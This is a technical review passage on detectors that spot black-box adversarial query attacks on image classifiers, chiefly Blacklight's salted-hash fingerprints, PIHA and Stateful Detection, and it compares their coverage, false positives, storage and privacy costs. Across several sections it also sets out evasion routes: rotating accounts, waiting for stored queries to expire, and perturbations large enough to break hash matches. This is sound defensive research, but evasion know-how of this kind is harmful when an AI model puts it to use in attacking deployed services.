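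Even an encoder that recognised every altered copy would flag honest users who send near-duplicates. A surveillance camera is an extreme case, since its account may send thousands of nearly identical stills. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) proposes to distinguish such streams from attacks by also examining how the classifier's scores change from one query to the next. It assumes that the scores of clean frames vary independently over time, while those of attack queries do not. This may not hold for a camera pointed at a slowly changing scene, where gradual changes in light could make the scores of successive frames correlated.

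## Matching queries by hash fingerprints

A detector that measures the distance from each query to every stored one slows down as the store grows. When Li and colleagues compared pixels directly on a six-core server, checking one 224 × 224 image against a million earlier images took 23 minutes. Hashes make the search much faster because a program can look up an exact match in a table without reading every entry. Li and colleagues' detector, Blacklight, reduces each image to 50 hashes and counts how many it shares with an earlier image.

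### Cryptographic and perceptual hashes

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length code. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-3 also makes it impractical to recover the data from the code. It always gives the same file the same code, but changing a single bit produces an unrelated code. A cryptographic hash of a whole image can therefore reveal only exact repeats, which an attacker can avoid by changing one pixel.

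A perceptual hash function gives similar codes to pictures that look alike. Programs usually compare two codes by their Hamming distance, the number of positions in which they differ. Online platforms use perceptual hashes to find copies of copyrighted pictures and child abuse images, even after someone has edited them. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) tests whether eight such systems still recognise a picture after common edits and whether they confuse unrelated pictures.

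Li and colleagues rejected perceptual hashes because their tolerance of edits also makes them match benign queries, such as several photos of one object. A gradual measure of similarity also helps an attacker who can see it. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) describes an attack that first moves a picture's hash far from the original hash, then reduces the visible distortion while keeping the hashes apart. A cryptographic hash gives no such guidance, because the distance between two hashes does not reflect how similar their inputs are.

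Blacklight applies a cryptographic hash to thousands of small, overlapping pieces of each image. Each hash shows only whether two pieces match exactly, but the number of matching pieces indicates how similar two images are.

### How Blacklight works

For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values on a scale from 0 to 255, Blacklight works as follows:

1. It adds a secret random offset to each value, wrapping around at 255. Every position in the image has its own offset, which is the same for all queries.
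2. It divides each result by 50 and rounds down, which leaves only six possible levels.
3. It joins the rows of the image into one long sequence.
4. It slides a window of 20 values along the sequence, one value at a time, which gives 3,072 − 20 + 1 = 3,053 windows.
5. It hashes each window with SHA-3 and a second secret value.
6. It keeps the 50 numerically largest hashes as the image's fingerprint and adds them to the store.
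7. If the fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored fingerprint, it flags the query and refuses to answer.

The first two steps, which Li and colleagues call salted quantisation, amount to this formula, where x is a value and s is its offset:

Q(x) = ⌊((x + s) mod 255) / 50⌋

These steps affect only the fingerprint. If Blacklight doesn't flag the query, the classifier receives the original image.

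Rounding absorbs small changes that stay within a bin. With a step of 50 and no offset, 100 and 149 both become level 2, so a change from one to the other doesn't alter the hashes. A change from 149 to 150 crosses a bin edge and alters the hash of every window that contains the value. When Li and colleagues increased the step from 1 to 50, Blacklight's coverage rose quickly and then levelled off. As the step approached 100, more than 0.1% of benign queries triggered false alarms.

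The settings were the same for all four datasets, except that MNIST and ImageNet had a longer window of 50 values. MNIST digits have large black backgrounds, and a longer window is more likely to include part of the digit. Longer windows reduce both false positives and coverage, since one altered value is enough to change a window's hash.

The secret value in step 5 stops attackers from calculating fingerprints themselves. Without it, they could test pictures on their own computers and submit only those that share few enough hashes with their earlier queries.

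The offsets in step 1 hide the bin edges. An attacker who knows there is an edge at 150 can change up to 20 windows by raising a single value from 149 to 150. With a secret offset for each value, only a change of about 50 levels is sure to cross an edge. Li and colleagues added the offsets in the 2022 conference version of their paper. Their 2020 preprint has the secret in the hash but not the offsets.

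The offsets also seem to remove a useful property of the preprint version, in which a window has the same hash wherever it appears in the image. If someone shifts a CIFAR-10 image one pixel to the right, at least 74 windows in each of the 32 rows keep their contents, for a total of 2,368 out of 3,053, which is enough for a match. In the 2022 version, each value moves to a position with a different offset, so almost no window hashes should still match.

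Because the formula wraps around at 255, it treats 0 and 255 as the same value, so an all-black image and an all-white one would have identical fingerprints. Wrapping at 256 would avoid this.

### Why the largest hashes form a consistent sample

Comparing all 3,053 hashes from each image would require a large store, so Blacklight compares samples. The sampling has to select mostly the same windows from similar images. If Blacklight drew 50 windows at random from each image, even two identical images would share on average only 50 × 50 / 3,053, or about 0.8, sampled windows.

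Keeping the largest hashes solves this problem. A hash is effectively random but depends only on the contents of its window, so identical images always yield the same 50 hashes. When two different images share a window, its hash is the same in both, so if it ranks among the top 50 in one, it will probably do so in the other.

A fingerprint can still lose a few of the hashes that the two images share. If an altered window's hash is large enough to enter the top 50, it pushes out the lowest hash there, which may be a shared one.

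Since the hashes behave like random numbers, the sample isn't biased towards any part of the image. Without the secrets, the attacker can't tell which windows are in the sample, so they have to alter windows throughout the image.

### The overlap theorem

The 2020 preprint by Li and colleagues contains a theorem on how likely two images are to match, which the 2022 paper only summarises. Let N be the number of hashes for each image, D the number that the other image lacks, S the size of the fingerprint and T the number of shared hashes that Blacklight tolerates. The probability that Blacklight flags the pair is at most:

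Q⁺(D) = Σ C(N − D, k) · C(D, S − k) / C(N, S), summed from k = T + 1 to the smaller of S and N − D

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If S hashes are drawn from N, of which N − D are shared, the formula gives the probability that more than T of those drawn are shared. The true probability is slightly lower because the formula assumes that both images keep the same shared hashes. In the preprint's measurements on CIFAR-10, the true probability was close to the formula's value.

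The same reasoning gives a limit on the average overlap:

expected number of shared hashes ≤ S(1 − D/N) = 50(1 − D/3,053)

If a quarter of the windows differ, the expected overlap is at most 37.5 and the probability of a match is at most about 99.99%. If half differ, the expected overlap is 25 and the probability is at most about 44%. If three-quarters differ, the probability is below one in 20,000. Blacklight therefore links two CIFAR-10 images if clearly fewer than half of their windows differ.

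### Few large changes and many small ones

Changing one value alters at most 20 windows, because only 20 windows contain it. An attacker therefore needs to change about 76 values, or 2.5% of the image, to alter half of the 3,053 windows. The changed values must be at least 20 apart, and each change must be large enough to cross a bin edge. If each value moves by 50 levels, the whole change has an ℓ2 size of about 1.7, well below the pixel detector's threshold of 5.069.

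Adjacent changes have much less effect because they alter many of the same windows. Suppose an attacker replaces an 8 × 8 pixel patch away from the edges. The patch covers 24 consecutive values in each of eight rows and alters at most 43 windows per row, or 344 in total. About 44 of the 50 hashes should remain, so Blacklight would link the two images. If the replacement changes each value by half the full scale, the ℓ2 distance is 6.9, beyond the pixel threshold.

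Small changes to every value, by contrast, can alter many windows. If the attacker changes every value by 1.5 levels out of 255, each has a roughly 3% chance of crossing an edge, and about half of the windows change, even though the ℓ2 size of the change is only 0.33. Blacklight can thus miss a copy very close to the source input in pixel distance but link one 20 times further away.

### A change that uses the full budget

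An ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 allows the attacker to change every value by 12.75 levels. With bins 50 levels wide, such a change crosses an edge about a quarter of the time. A 20-value window keeps its hash only if none of its values crosses an edge:

(1 − 12.75/50)²⁰ ≈ 0.0028, or about 0.3%

On average, only eight or nine of the 3,053 windows would survive, and the two fingerprints would share 0.14 hashes. Blacklight would almost certainly treat the copy as unrelated to the source input.

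The sixth level covers only five values, which lowers the result to about 0.2%. The calculation assumes that the values lie independently and evenly within their bins. The random offsets in the 2022 version make this nearly true for any picture. In the preprint version, neighbouring values in a smooth area such as a clear sky lie at nearly the same place in their bins and tend to cross an edge together, so more windows there would survive.

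Two perturbed copies of the same source input are no easier to link. The randomly changed copies in the earlier CIFAR-10 example were 3.92 apart and differ by 25.5 levels in about half of their values. Each value therefore has a 25.5% chance of falling into different bins in the two copies, the same as before. Blacklight would miss these copies, although the pixel detector would catch them.

The perturbation budget doesn't force an attacker's queries to collide in Blacklight, contrary to what Li and colleagues claim. Blacklight can detect attacks only because their steps are much smaller than the budget allows.

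NES usually adds noise of 0.001, or about a quarter of one level out of 255. Two noisy samples of the same picture differ by about 0.29 levels per value on average, so almost 90% of the windows still match. The fingerprints then share about 44 hashes, so Blacklight should flag the second sample.

HopSkipJump takes longer to detect because it starts with large jumps. Its first binary search moves between the source input and an unrelated starting picture. If these differ by an average of 64 levels per value, the search moves 32 levels from the starting picture to its first picture, then 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 between later ones. After the 2-level step, about 22 hashes match, which is too few for Blacklight to flag. After the 1-level step, about 33 match, so Blacklight should flag the sixth picture in the search, or the seventh query if the attack also submits the starting picture.

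### Results on unmodified attacks

In their 2022 tests, Li and colleagues ran eight attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. Each attack used 1,000 source inputs from each dataset, except ImageNet, which supplied 500. Each attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label within 100,000 queries. The perturbation budget was 0.05, or 0.1 for ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST, which would otherwise have failed too often.

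Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. The table gives its coverage and the average number of queries up to the first detection.

| Attack | Coverage, CIFAR-10 | Queries to detection, CIFAR-10 | Coverage, ImageNet | Queries to detection, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES with scores | 98.3% | 2 | 99.4% | 2 |
| NES with labels only | 98.7% | 2 | 98.2% | 2 |
| Boundary Attack | 64.4% | 25 | 95.1% | 42 |
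| ECO | 99.4% | 2 | 99.6% | 2 |
| HopSkipJump | 97.1% | 7 | 98.7% | 7 |
| QEBA | 96.9% | 6 | 98.3% | 6 |
| SurFree | 96.8% | 8 | 97.6% | 7 |
| Policy-Driven | 97.3% | 7 | 99.1% | 8 |

(QEBA and Policy-Driven are variants of HopSkipJump.) The detection times for NES and HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 match the estimates above.

When Blacklight rejected every query it flagged, none of the attacks succeeded, even if the attacker kept sending queries up to the limit. The strongest evidence comes from attacks that work well without a defence, such as HopSkipJump, which otherwise succeeded every time on CIFAR-10, after 1,205 queries on average. Label-only NES succeeded only 20% of the time on ImageNet and 1% on MNIST even without Blacklight, so its failure is weak evidence that the detector works.

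The Boundary Attack has the lowest coverage because it approaches the source input slowly and takes long steps at first. On CIFAR-10, more than a third of its queries escaped detection, but the attack still failed because the queries it needs to finish have the shortest steps and are the easiest to detect. It never succeeded, even when Li and colleagues extended the limit to a million queries.

In tests, Blacklight also detected every attack attempted with Sparse-RS, which searches for a single patch that makes the classifier mislabel any picture containing it. Detection took an average of 8 to 14 queries, depending on the dataset, with coverage of at least 97.6%. Patch attacks suit Blacklight's method of comparison because a patch leaves most windows outside it unchanged.

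The 2020 preprint reports similar results from a smaller test, with five of the eight attacks and a tenth as many source inputs. On CIFAR-10, coverage was 96.4% for HopSkipJump and 68.8% for the Boundary Attack. Results differed more for label-only NES on ImageNet, where detection took six queries in the preprint and two in the later test. The preprint's detector also lacked the secret offsets, so the two sets of results aren't for exactly the same system.

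### False positives

With the limit set at 25 shared hashes, Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of benign images in each of the four datasets. The rate was higher for larger collections and for related images. When Li and colleagues sent it a million ImageNet training images without clearing its stored hashes, it flagged about 3,700 of them (0.37%).

Part of this increase probably comes from the size of the store. The preprint equates the false positive rate with the probability that two benign images match, but a new benign query becomes a false positive if it matches any fingerprint in the store. Even a very small probability for each pair adds up over a million comparisons.

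For a harder test, Li and colleagues searched Flickr for 20 ImageNet labels and collected 80,000 photographs for each. The false positive rate again averaged 0.37%, but ranged from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". It was 1.74% on frames from YouTube videos of celebrities. The perceptual hash dHash, which records whether each pixel in a shrunken image is brighter than its neighbour, wrongly flagged over 10% of the Flickr images and 67% of the video frames.

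Li and colleagues left exact duplicates out of these tests, removing an average of 1,036 images for each Flickr label and 33,227 of the 587,137 video frames. Blacklight would have flagged all of them, since identical images have identical fingerprints. Counting them would raise the average false alarm rate to about 1.7% on Flickr and 7.3% on the video frames. A service that often receives the same picture twice could avoid some of these false alarms by returning its earlier answer to an exact repeat, since an attacker would learn nothing new from it.

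Plain backgrounds could cause further false alarms. Two photographs of different products on pure white backgrounds have identical windows wherever both are white. If the shared white area covers well over half of the picture, the overlap formula predicts a false match.

### PIHA

A perceptual hash can recognise some of the altered copies that Blacklight misses. *PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) proposed a detector with a purpose-built perceptual hash. According to Feng and colleagues, PIHA first applies a low-pass filter to smooth out fine detail, then converts the image to HSV (hue, saturation and value) or YCbCr, colour formats that separate colour from brightness. Finally, it divides the image into blocks and computes the hash from them with local binary patterns, a standard way of describing texture.

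A basic local binary pattern compares a pixel with each of its eight neighbours, recording 1 if the neighbour is at least as bright and 0 if it is darker. If the central pixel has a value of 100 and two of its neighbours have values of 104 and 97, those neighbours get 1 and 0. Brightening the whole image by 12.75 levels raises all three values but doesn't change their order, so the pattern stays the same.

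PIHA should therefore link a uniformly brightened copy to its source input, as long as few values reach their maximum. Adding the same amount to red, green and blue also leaves the hue unchanged, so this holds whether the patterns come from the hue or the brightness. The same brightening would change almost all of Blacklight's windows.

Random noise is more of a problem for local binary patterns. In a smooth area, neighbouring values are almost equal, so a tiny change can reverse their order. The low-pass filter averages out much of the noise before the comparison. A shift of several pixels can still move details into different blocks, and a rotation changes which neighbour lies in which direction. The hash is therefore much more robust to changes in brightness than to large shifts or rotations.

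PIHA compares each query's hash with the nearest one in a store shared by all users and rejects the query if the Hamming distance is too small. Feng and colleagues adapted existing attacks to evade recent stateful detectors such as Blacklight and PIHA. They report that without this adaptation, the attacks succeeded almost 0% of the time.

The same tolerance may cause PIHA to reject an honest user's brightened copy of an earlier upload. Blacklight would usually accept the copy, because brightening changes the image too much for the fingerprints to match.

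## Storing past queries and responding to a match

A detector can link a new query only to queries still in its store, whichever measure of similarity it uses. The operator therefore has to decide whose queries to compare, how long to keep them, and what to do when two match.

### Separate and shared stores

Stateful Detection keeps a separate store for each account, so it never compares pictures from different accounts, even nearly identical ones. Chen, Carlini and Wagner accept this because they expect the attacker to need something like a valid credit card or phone number for each new account.

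They count the accounts that an attacker loses, but a careful attacker need not lose any, because the detector doesn't test the first 50 queries on an account. The Boundary Attack's average of 14,720 queries would fit into 295 accounts without detection. That is about as many as the 288 accounts the attack uses up when the operator closes each flagged one, but all 295 would stay open. If the operator deletes queries after 100 hours, the attacker could reuse the same accounts for a new picture every 100 hours and would pay for them only once.

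A shared store closes this loophole because it ignores which account a query comes from. Li and colleagues chose one for Blacklight because attackers commonly control many fake accounts and internet addresses. A detector with a shared store can also handle several attacks at once. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) mixed the first 200 queries from each of four attacks into a stream of ordinary images, so that one query in a hundred belonged to an attack. Their detector, which judges groups of linked queries, found 97% of the attack queries when the attacks targeted the same picture and 94% when they targeted different ones.

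The drawback of a shared store is that it can match queries from unrelated customers. If two customers upload the same news photograph, their queries would match in a shared store but not if each customer had a separate store. With the same threshold and retention period, a shared store flags everything separate stores would flag, and usually more.

### Banning, rejecting and misleading

The simplest response to a match is to close the account, but then a false alarm locks an honest customer out of the service. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set their threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%, but acknowledge that a lower rate may be necessary in practice. If the 0.1% rate applied independently to every query, a customer who sent 1,000 pictures would have a 63% chance of losing the account.

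Chen, Carlini and Wagner's option of delaying an account's closure gives the attacker extra answers. If the operator waits until the account's total number of queries reaches the next power of two, an attack might need only half as many accounts. If the operator instead checks each time the total has grown by 10%, their most effective attack would still need 88 accounts, down from 97.

Li and colleagues prefer to reject the flagged query and leave the account open. They argue that false alarms then have little effect on honest users, but this understates the effect on someone who needs that particular picture labelled. Every further attempt would match the same stored fingerprint until the operator clears the store. If an app loses its connection before the answer arrives and automatically resends the picture, the user may never get a label. The attacker also learns from rejections which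 queries matched. Rejection stops an attack only if the detector catches most of the attack's queries.

A third option is to return misleading answers, perhaps while trying to identify the attacker. Li and colleagues point out that this takes more computation and record-keeping, and that the operator has to avoid giving the attacker valid answers by mistake. A false alarm is also worse than it is when the system rejects queries, because an honest user would receive a wrong label with no reason to doubt it.

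The choice of response depends partly on what share of flagged queries come from attackers. Suppose a detector catches 98% of attack queries and wrongly flags 0.1% of benign ones. If one query in a hundred belongs to an attack, as in the simulations by Li, Zhang and colleagues, about 91% of flagged queries come from attacks. If only one in 100,000 does, the share falls to about 1%, and an operator who closed every flagged account would mostly punish honest customers.

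### Blacklight and Stateful Detection compared

Li and colleagues ran five attacks on CIFAR-10 against both detectors and rejected every query that either one flagged. The third column of the table shows Stateful Detection's coverage adjusted for its maximum possible value.

| Attack | Stateful Detection's coverage | Share of its maximum | Blacklight's coverage | Attack success rate against Stateful Detection |
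|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES with scores | 1.8% | 92% | 98.4% | 97% |
| NES with labels only | 1.3% | 66% | 98.4% | 85% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0% | 51% | 68.8% | 82% |
| ECO | 1.8% | 92% | 99.6% | 78% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 87% | 96.4% | 100% |

Because it empties its store after each detection, Stateful Detection can flag at most one query in 51, or 1.96%. Zheng and colleagues correct for this by multiplying coverage by 51, as in the third column. After this correction, Stateful Detection made at least 87% of its possible detections against three of the five attacks. It did worse against label-only NES and the Boundary Attack. In Chen, Carlini and Wagner's own tests of these two attacks, however, which used different settings, it made almost exactly the maximum number of detections.

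Li and colleagues think that Stateful Detection clears its store because searching a large one would be too slow. Zheng and colleagues give another reason. Their experiment treats all the attack's queries as coming from one user, and clearing the store simulates the attacker switching to a new account, which starts with an empty store. On this reading, the low coverage comes from keeping a separate store for each account.

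The comparison therefore doesn't show that hashes recognise altered copies better than learned features. A fairer test would use Chen, Carlini and Wagner's encoder with a shared store that the operator doesn't clear after a match, so that every similar query from the 51st onwards could trigger a detection. The attack success rates do show that rejecting queries is the wrong response for Stateful Detection as designed, since the attacker still gets answers to more than 98% of them. Blacklight reduced the success rate of all five attacks to zero.

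### The cost of waiting

An attacker who knew exactly which query would trigger a detection could stop just before it and wait for the stored queries to expire. Chen, Carlini and Wagner estimate how long this would take with a single account. Their most effective attack, which disguises its queries with a neural network, triggers 97 detections. If the operator keeps queries for 100 hours, the attacker has to wait 97 times, a total of 9,700 hours, or about 404 days. The unmodified Boundary Attack, with 288 detections, would take more than three years.

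If the operator instead keeps each account's latest 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones by sending 10,000 unrelated pictures. At Google's price at the time, $1.50 per 1,000 queries, this costs $15 each time and about $1,500 for the whole attack, compared with $20 without a detector.

Both estimates depend on the attacker having only one account. Anyone who can open another for less than $15 would do that instead of paying to push out old queries. With ten accounts in rotation, the 404 days shrink to about 40.

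Storing past queries costs the operator little. Google limited each user to 1,800 queries a minute, or 10.8 million in 100 hours. Stateful Detection's encodings of that many pictures take up 5.5 gigabytes, which Chen, Carlini and Wagner priced at $0.14 a month to store.

Blacklight needs about three times as much space per query as Stateful Detection. Each fingerprint contains 50 hashes of 32 bytes, or 1,600 bytes, so a service with ten million queries a day would need 16 gigabytes for each day of queries it keeps. But Blacklight is much faster to search. On a desktop computer, Li and colleagues could compare a query with 100,000 earlier ones in a few milliseconds, and the time hardly increased as the store grew, whereas Stateful Detection's search time increased in proportion to the number of stored queries.

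A shared store can't grow forever. Li and colleagues suggest clearing it every day or two. The detector in *Query Provenance Analysis* moves its less suspicious records from memory to disk, and deletes everything every 24 hours.

Li and colleagues tested an attacker who stops after each rejection and resumes once the operator has cleared the store. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump was the fastest attack, needing 1,092 resets to make 1,125 queries. If the operator clears the store daily, that takes three years at about one query a day. The Boundary Attack made nearly three queries a day because its early steps are longer, but it needed 2,285 resets, or more than six years. Label-only NES would have taken 180 years.

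These times are for attacking one picture. Queries from attacks on unrelated pictures rarely match each other, so an attacker could run a thousand attacks in parallel and have a thousand adversarial examples after the same three years. The attacks in this test were also targeted, and untargeted ones can be much shorter. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that untargeted SurFree needed an average of 167 queries on CIFAR-10 without a defence. At one query a day, an attack of that length would take less than six months.

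A shared store with a fixed size would be even weaker. If it held the latest million queries on a service that receives ten million a day, legitimate queries would push out each attack query after 2.4 hours, without any effort from the attacker. HopSkipJump could then finish in about 109 days.

### Honest queries that resemble each other

False positive rates measured on random test images are a poor guide to the rates on services whose users send related pictures. On unrelated ImageNet pictures, Li, Zhang and colleagues found false positive rates of at most 0.14% for Blacklight and 0.10% for PIHA. They then used each frame of a video as a query, taking 100 random videos at a time from YouTube Faces, a collection made for face recognition research. Blacklight flagged 31.68% of the frames, PIHA 23.66%, and their own detector 0.23%. Blacklight and PIHA compare each query with the closest earlier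 one, and successive frames are almost identical whenever the camera and the person stay still.

Surveillance cameras are an even harder case. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* tested Blacklight on 100 sequences of 50 successive camera stills. Blacklight flagged all 100 sequences with its CIFAR-10 settings and 96 with its ImageNet settings. For sequences of random images, it flagged 0 and 18 respectively. Retuning Blacklight removed all these false alarms, but it then detected only 53 and 41 of 100 attack sequences. Hooda and colleagues analyse this trade-off formally.

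The same paper's detector, which also examines how the classifier's scores change over time, flagged all of the attacks and none of the benign sequences. The test kept the stills in their original order; shuffling them would have hidden any gradual drift in the scores. But the researchers had also used stills from this camera collection to set the thresholds, so the detector may do less well on other cameras.

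(The paper gives an average "false positive rate" of 42% for Blacklight in a separate ImageNet test, but defines this as the share of flagged queries that were benign. It isn't comparable with the other rates here.)

An operator could exempt customers known to send camera footage, but an exempt account would be the obvious one for an attacker to open or steal.

These tests don't cover retries or edited copies. A user may crop a photograph and try again after an unhelpful answer, or a shop may upload one product picture with several different captions. Blacklight would match an exact retry and probably a copy with a small caption. How often such matches occur depends on the service, and the tests all use research collections or public photographs and videos rather than a working service's query log. An operator could measure the rate by running the detector on live traffic for a while without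 acting on its matches.

### Privacy

A longer retention period slows down an attacker who waits for old queries to be deleted, but it also keeps more information about honest users. Storing features instead of pictures reduces the privacy risk but does not remove it. Stateful Detection's encoder is designed to give similar pictures similar encodings, so anyone who obtained both the store and the encoder could search the stored encodings for pictures resembling a given one.

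Blacklight's hashes reveal less, because nobody can test a picture against them without the secret value. But the operator has that value and could check whether anyone had submitted a particular picture since the last reset. Li and colleagues suggest replacing the secret value at each reset.

An operator who closes accounts after a match needs a record of who sent each query, but one who only rejects the matching queries can keep a shared store without names.

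But a shared store that rejects matches can reveal one user's activity to another. Someone with a copy of a confidential scan could find out whether anyone had sent it to the service that day by submitting it once from a new account. If Blacklight rejects it, someone has almost certainly already sent the same picture or a very similar one. Keeping a separate store for each account avoids this problem, because a new account's first query has nothing to match. Returning the earlier answer to an exact repeat, instead of rejecting it, would also hide whether that exact picture had been sent before.

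## How detection falls as perturbations grow

Hooda and colleagues give two theorems on the trade-off between detecting widely spaced attack queries and wrongly flagging legitimate ones. Each gives an upper bound, at a given false positive rate, on the detection rate, which is the probability that the detector matches a noisy copy to its source input. The theorems apply to random noise of the kind NES adds, whereas the triangle-inequality conditions cover the worst case.

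### A detector that rounds every value

The first theorem is about a very simple feature extractor, which rounds each of an image's d values to the nearest whole number:

H(x) = ⌊x + 0.5⌋

The detector rounds each value into a bin of width 1 and flags a query only if all its rounded values match those of an earlier query. Hooda and colleagues assume that every natural image has its own set of bins and lies near their centre, with some random variation. This assumption is close to the best case for the operator, because two different images can match only if the variation moves one of them across the edge of a bin.

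The attacker submits a natural image x and then a copy, x + δ, in which every value has Gaussian noise with standard deviation β. The theorem gives this limit:

detection rate ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))ᵈ × (1 − α)

Here α is the false positive rate, which in this model is the chance that a natural image lands outside its own bins. Φ(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable is below z.

With probability 1 − α, the source input is in its own bins, and a copy then escapes detection if the noise moves it out of them. This is least likely when the source input is exactly at the centre, so the proof assumes it is there. A single value then leaves its bin if its noise exceeds 0.5 in either direction, which has a probability of 2 − 2Φ(0.5/β).

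Raising that probability to the power d gives the chance that every value leaves its bin. But the copy escapes if even one value does, and the chance of that is much higher:

1 − (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)ᵈ

The published limit is still valid, because it underestimates the chance of escape and so sets the ceiling too high. But it is so loose that it rules out almost nothing. For a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072), the published ceiling doesn't fall to 50% until β is about 1,770 times the width of a bin.

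With the corrected term, the ceiling falls abruptly over a narrow range of noise:

| β, in bin widths | Chance that a given value leaves its bin | Chance that the copy escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.00006% | 0.2% |
| 0.12 | 0.003% | 9% |
| 0.15 | 0.09% | 93% |
| 0.20 | 1.2% | almost 100% |

The fall is steep because the noise has 3,072 opportunities to push a value over an edge, and one is enough.

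Even the corrected ceiling overstates the detection rate, because real images don't sit exactly at the centre of their bins. Suppose natural images vary around the centre with a standard deviation of 0.098, which produces a false positive rate of 0.1%. At β = 0.1, the detector then catches only about a third of the copies, compared with a ceiling of 99.8%, because the variation and the noise together move the rest out of their bins. A detector that requires an exact match of the whole image is therefore very fragile. Blacklight is less fragile because it requires only about half of its windows to match.

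### A limit for other feature extractors

The second theorem replaces rounding with any feature extractor H that stretches or shrinks distances by a limited factor. For every pair of inputs:

K_L ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U ‖x₁ − x₂‖

K_L is the smallest factor by which H multiplies a distance, and K_U is the largest. The detector flags a query if its features lie within τ of those of a stored query. M is the mean distance between two natural images, before H converts them. The derivation has four steps:

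1. If the detector matches a copy to its source input, their features are at most τ apart, so the noise has a length ‖δ‖ of at most τ/K_L.
2. Any two natural images within τ/K_U of each other collide. If only a share α of natural pairs collide, at least 1 − α of them must be further apart than τ/K_U.
3. By Markov's inequality, the share of pairs further apart than some distance is at most the mean distance divided by that distance. So 1 − α ≤ M × K_U/τ, which means that τ can't exceed K_U × M/(1 − α).
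4. Putting this largest τ into the first step gives the greatest length of noise that the detector can tolerate:

R = (K_U/K_L) × M/(1 − α)

The detection rate is therefore at most the chance that the noise is no longer than R:

detection rate ≤ γ(d/2, R²/2β²) / Γ(d/2)

Γ is the gamma function and γ is the lower incomplete gamma function. Their ratio is the standard formula for this probability when the noise is Gaussian.

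In high dimensions, the length of Gaussian noise hardly varies. For a CIFAR-10 image, it is nearly always within 4% of β√d, or 55.4β. The ceiling therefore drops from practically 100% to practically zero as β√d rises past R.

R is very large. Suppose two unrelated CIFAR-10 images typically differ by a quarter of the scale in each value, so that M is about 13.9. Even if H preserves every distance exactly, so that K_U equals K_L, the theorem allows perfect detection until β reaches 0.25, which is 250 times the noise that NES normally uses. Chen, Carlini and Wagner's pixel detector preserves distances exactly, but it would fail once β passes 0.065, because two independently noisy copies are about β√(2d) apart, which would then exceed its threshold of 5.069.

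Most of this gap comes from Markov's inequality, which uses only the mean distance between natural images and ignores the few unusually close pairs that cause false alarms. The false positive rate α also barely affects the ceiling in the range that matters to an operator, since raising α from 0.1% to 1% increases R by less than 1%. Because α is the rate for a single pair of images, an operator with a large store would need an α far below 0.1%.

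The theorem also requires K_L to be greater than zero, which means that different images must always have different features. Stateful Detection's encoder compresses 3,072 values into 256, and no continuous function can do that without giving some different images the same features. Its K_L is therefore zero, which makes R infinite and the ceiling always 100%. Blacklight and PIHA don't fit the theorem either, as Hooda and colleagues acknowledge, because their features change in jumps. The theorem shows that more noise makes detection harder, but an operator can't use it to estimate a detection rate.

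### Measurements with random noise

Hooda and colleagues also measured the trade-off directly for Blacklight and PIHA. They counted false positives at many thresholds, using a million images from ImageNet and a million from TinyImages, the collection of 32 × 32 images that CIFAR-10 comes from. For PIHA on ImageNet, they used 100,000 images and extrapolated. To measure detection, they added Gaussian noise of four strengths to 100 images.

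In every case, a higher detection rate came with more false positives, and stronger noise led to more false positives at the same detection rate. PIHA reached higher detection rates than Blacklight on TinyImages. On ImageNet, both detectors did badly once β exceeded 0.01.

Blacklight's longer window on ImageNet probably accounts for much of its decline. Noise with β = 0.01 (on a scale from 0 to 1) moves a value by an average of two levels out of 255, so the value has a 4% chance of crossing the edge of a 50-level bin. The table below, calculated in the same way as the earlier examples, shows how many of the 50 hashes a noisy copy should share with its source input.

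| β | 20-value window (TinyImages) | 50-value window (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 9 | fewer than 1 |

An operator could still detect copies that share six hashes by accepting more false positives. If the copies share no hashes, no threshold can separate them from unrelated pictures.

Hooda and colleagues suggest that PIHA does better because its ratio K_U/K_L is larger. They compared 10,000 ImageNet pictures with noisy copies. For each pair, they divided the distance between features by the distance between pixels, and the results varied more for PIHA. But a larger ratio only raises the theorem's upper limit on detection, which doesn't make a detector catch more copies. An extractor that distorted distances erratically would also have a large ratio. PIHA's low-pass filter, which removes much of the noise, is a simpler explanation.

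### Larger budgets against Blacklight

Li and colleagues also tested complete attacks, which involve more than random noise, at budgets that allow more visible changes to the image. On CIFAR-10, they raised the perturbation budget in steps from 0.05 to 0.2 and ran each of five attacks 20 times at each budget. For the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, they again scaled the ℓ2 budget to the image size, so budgets of 0.15 and 0.2 correspond to unscaled ℓ2 distances of 8.3 and 11.1. For NES and ECO, they used the ℓ∞ norm.

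The table shows the attack detection rate with Blacklight's usual limit of 25 shared hashes and with a stricter limit of 15.

| Attack | Budget 0.05 or 0.1, either limit | 0.15, limit 25 | 0.2, limit 25 | 0.15, limit 15 | 0.2, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES (both versions) and ECO | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 75% | 40% | 100% | 95% |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 55% | 40% | 80% | 40% |

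These samples are small. A rate of 40% means eight attacks out of 20, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 64%. For HopSkipJump at a budget of 0.15 with the stricter limit, the 2020 preprint by Li and colleagues gives 70% instead of 80%, a difference of two attacks. But chance can't explain a fall from 100% to 40%.

Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 lets Blacklight link two pictures when up to about 70% of their windows differ, rather than about half. If every value changes by the same amount, it can link them after a change of up to about 2.9 levels instead of 1.7. The lower limit gives a false positive rate of 0.74%, or 7,400 false alarms on a service that receives a million benign queries a day.

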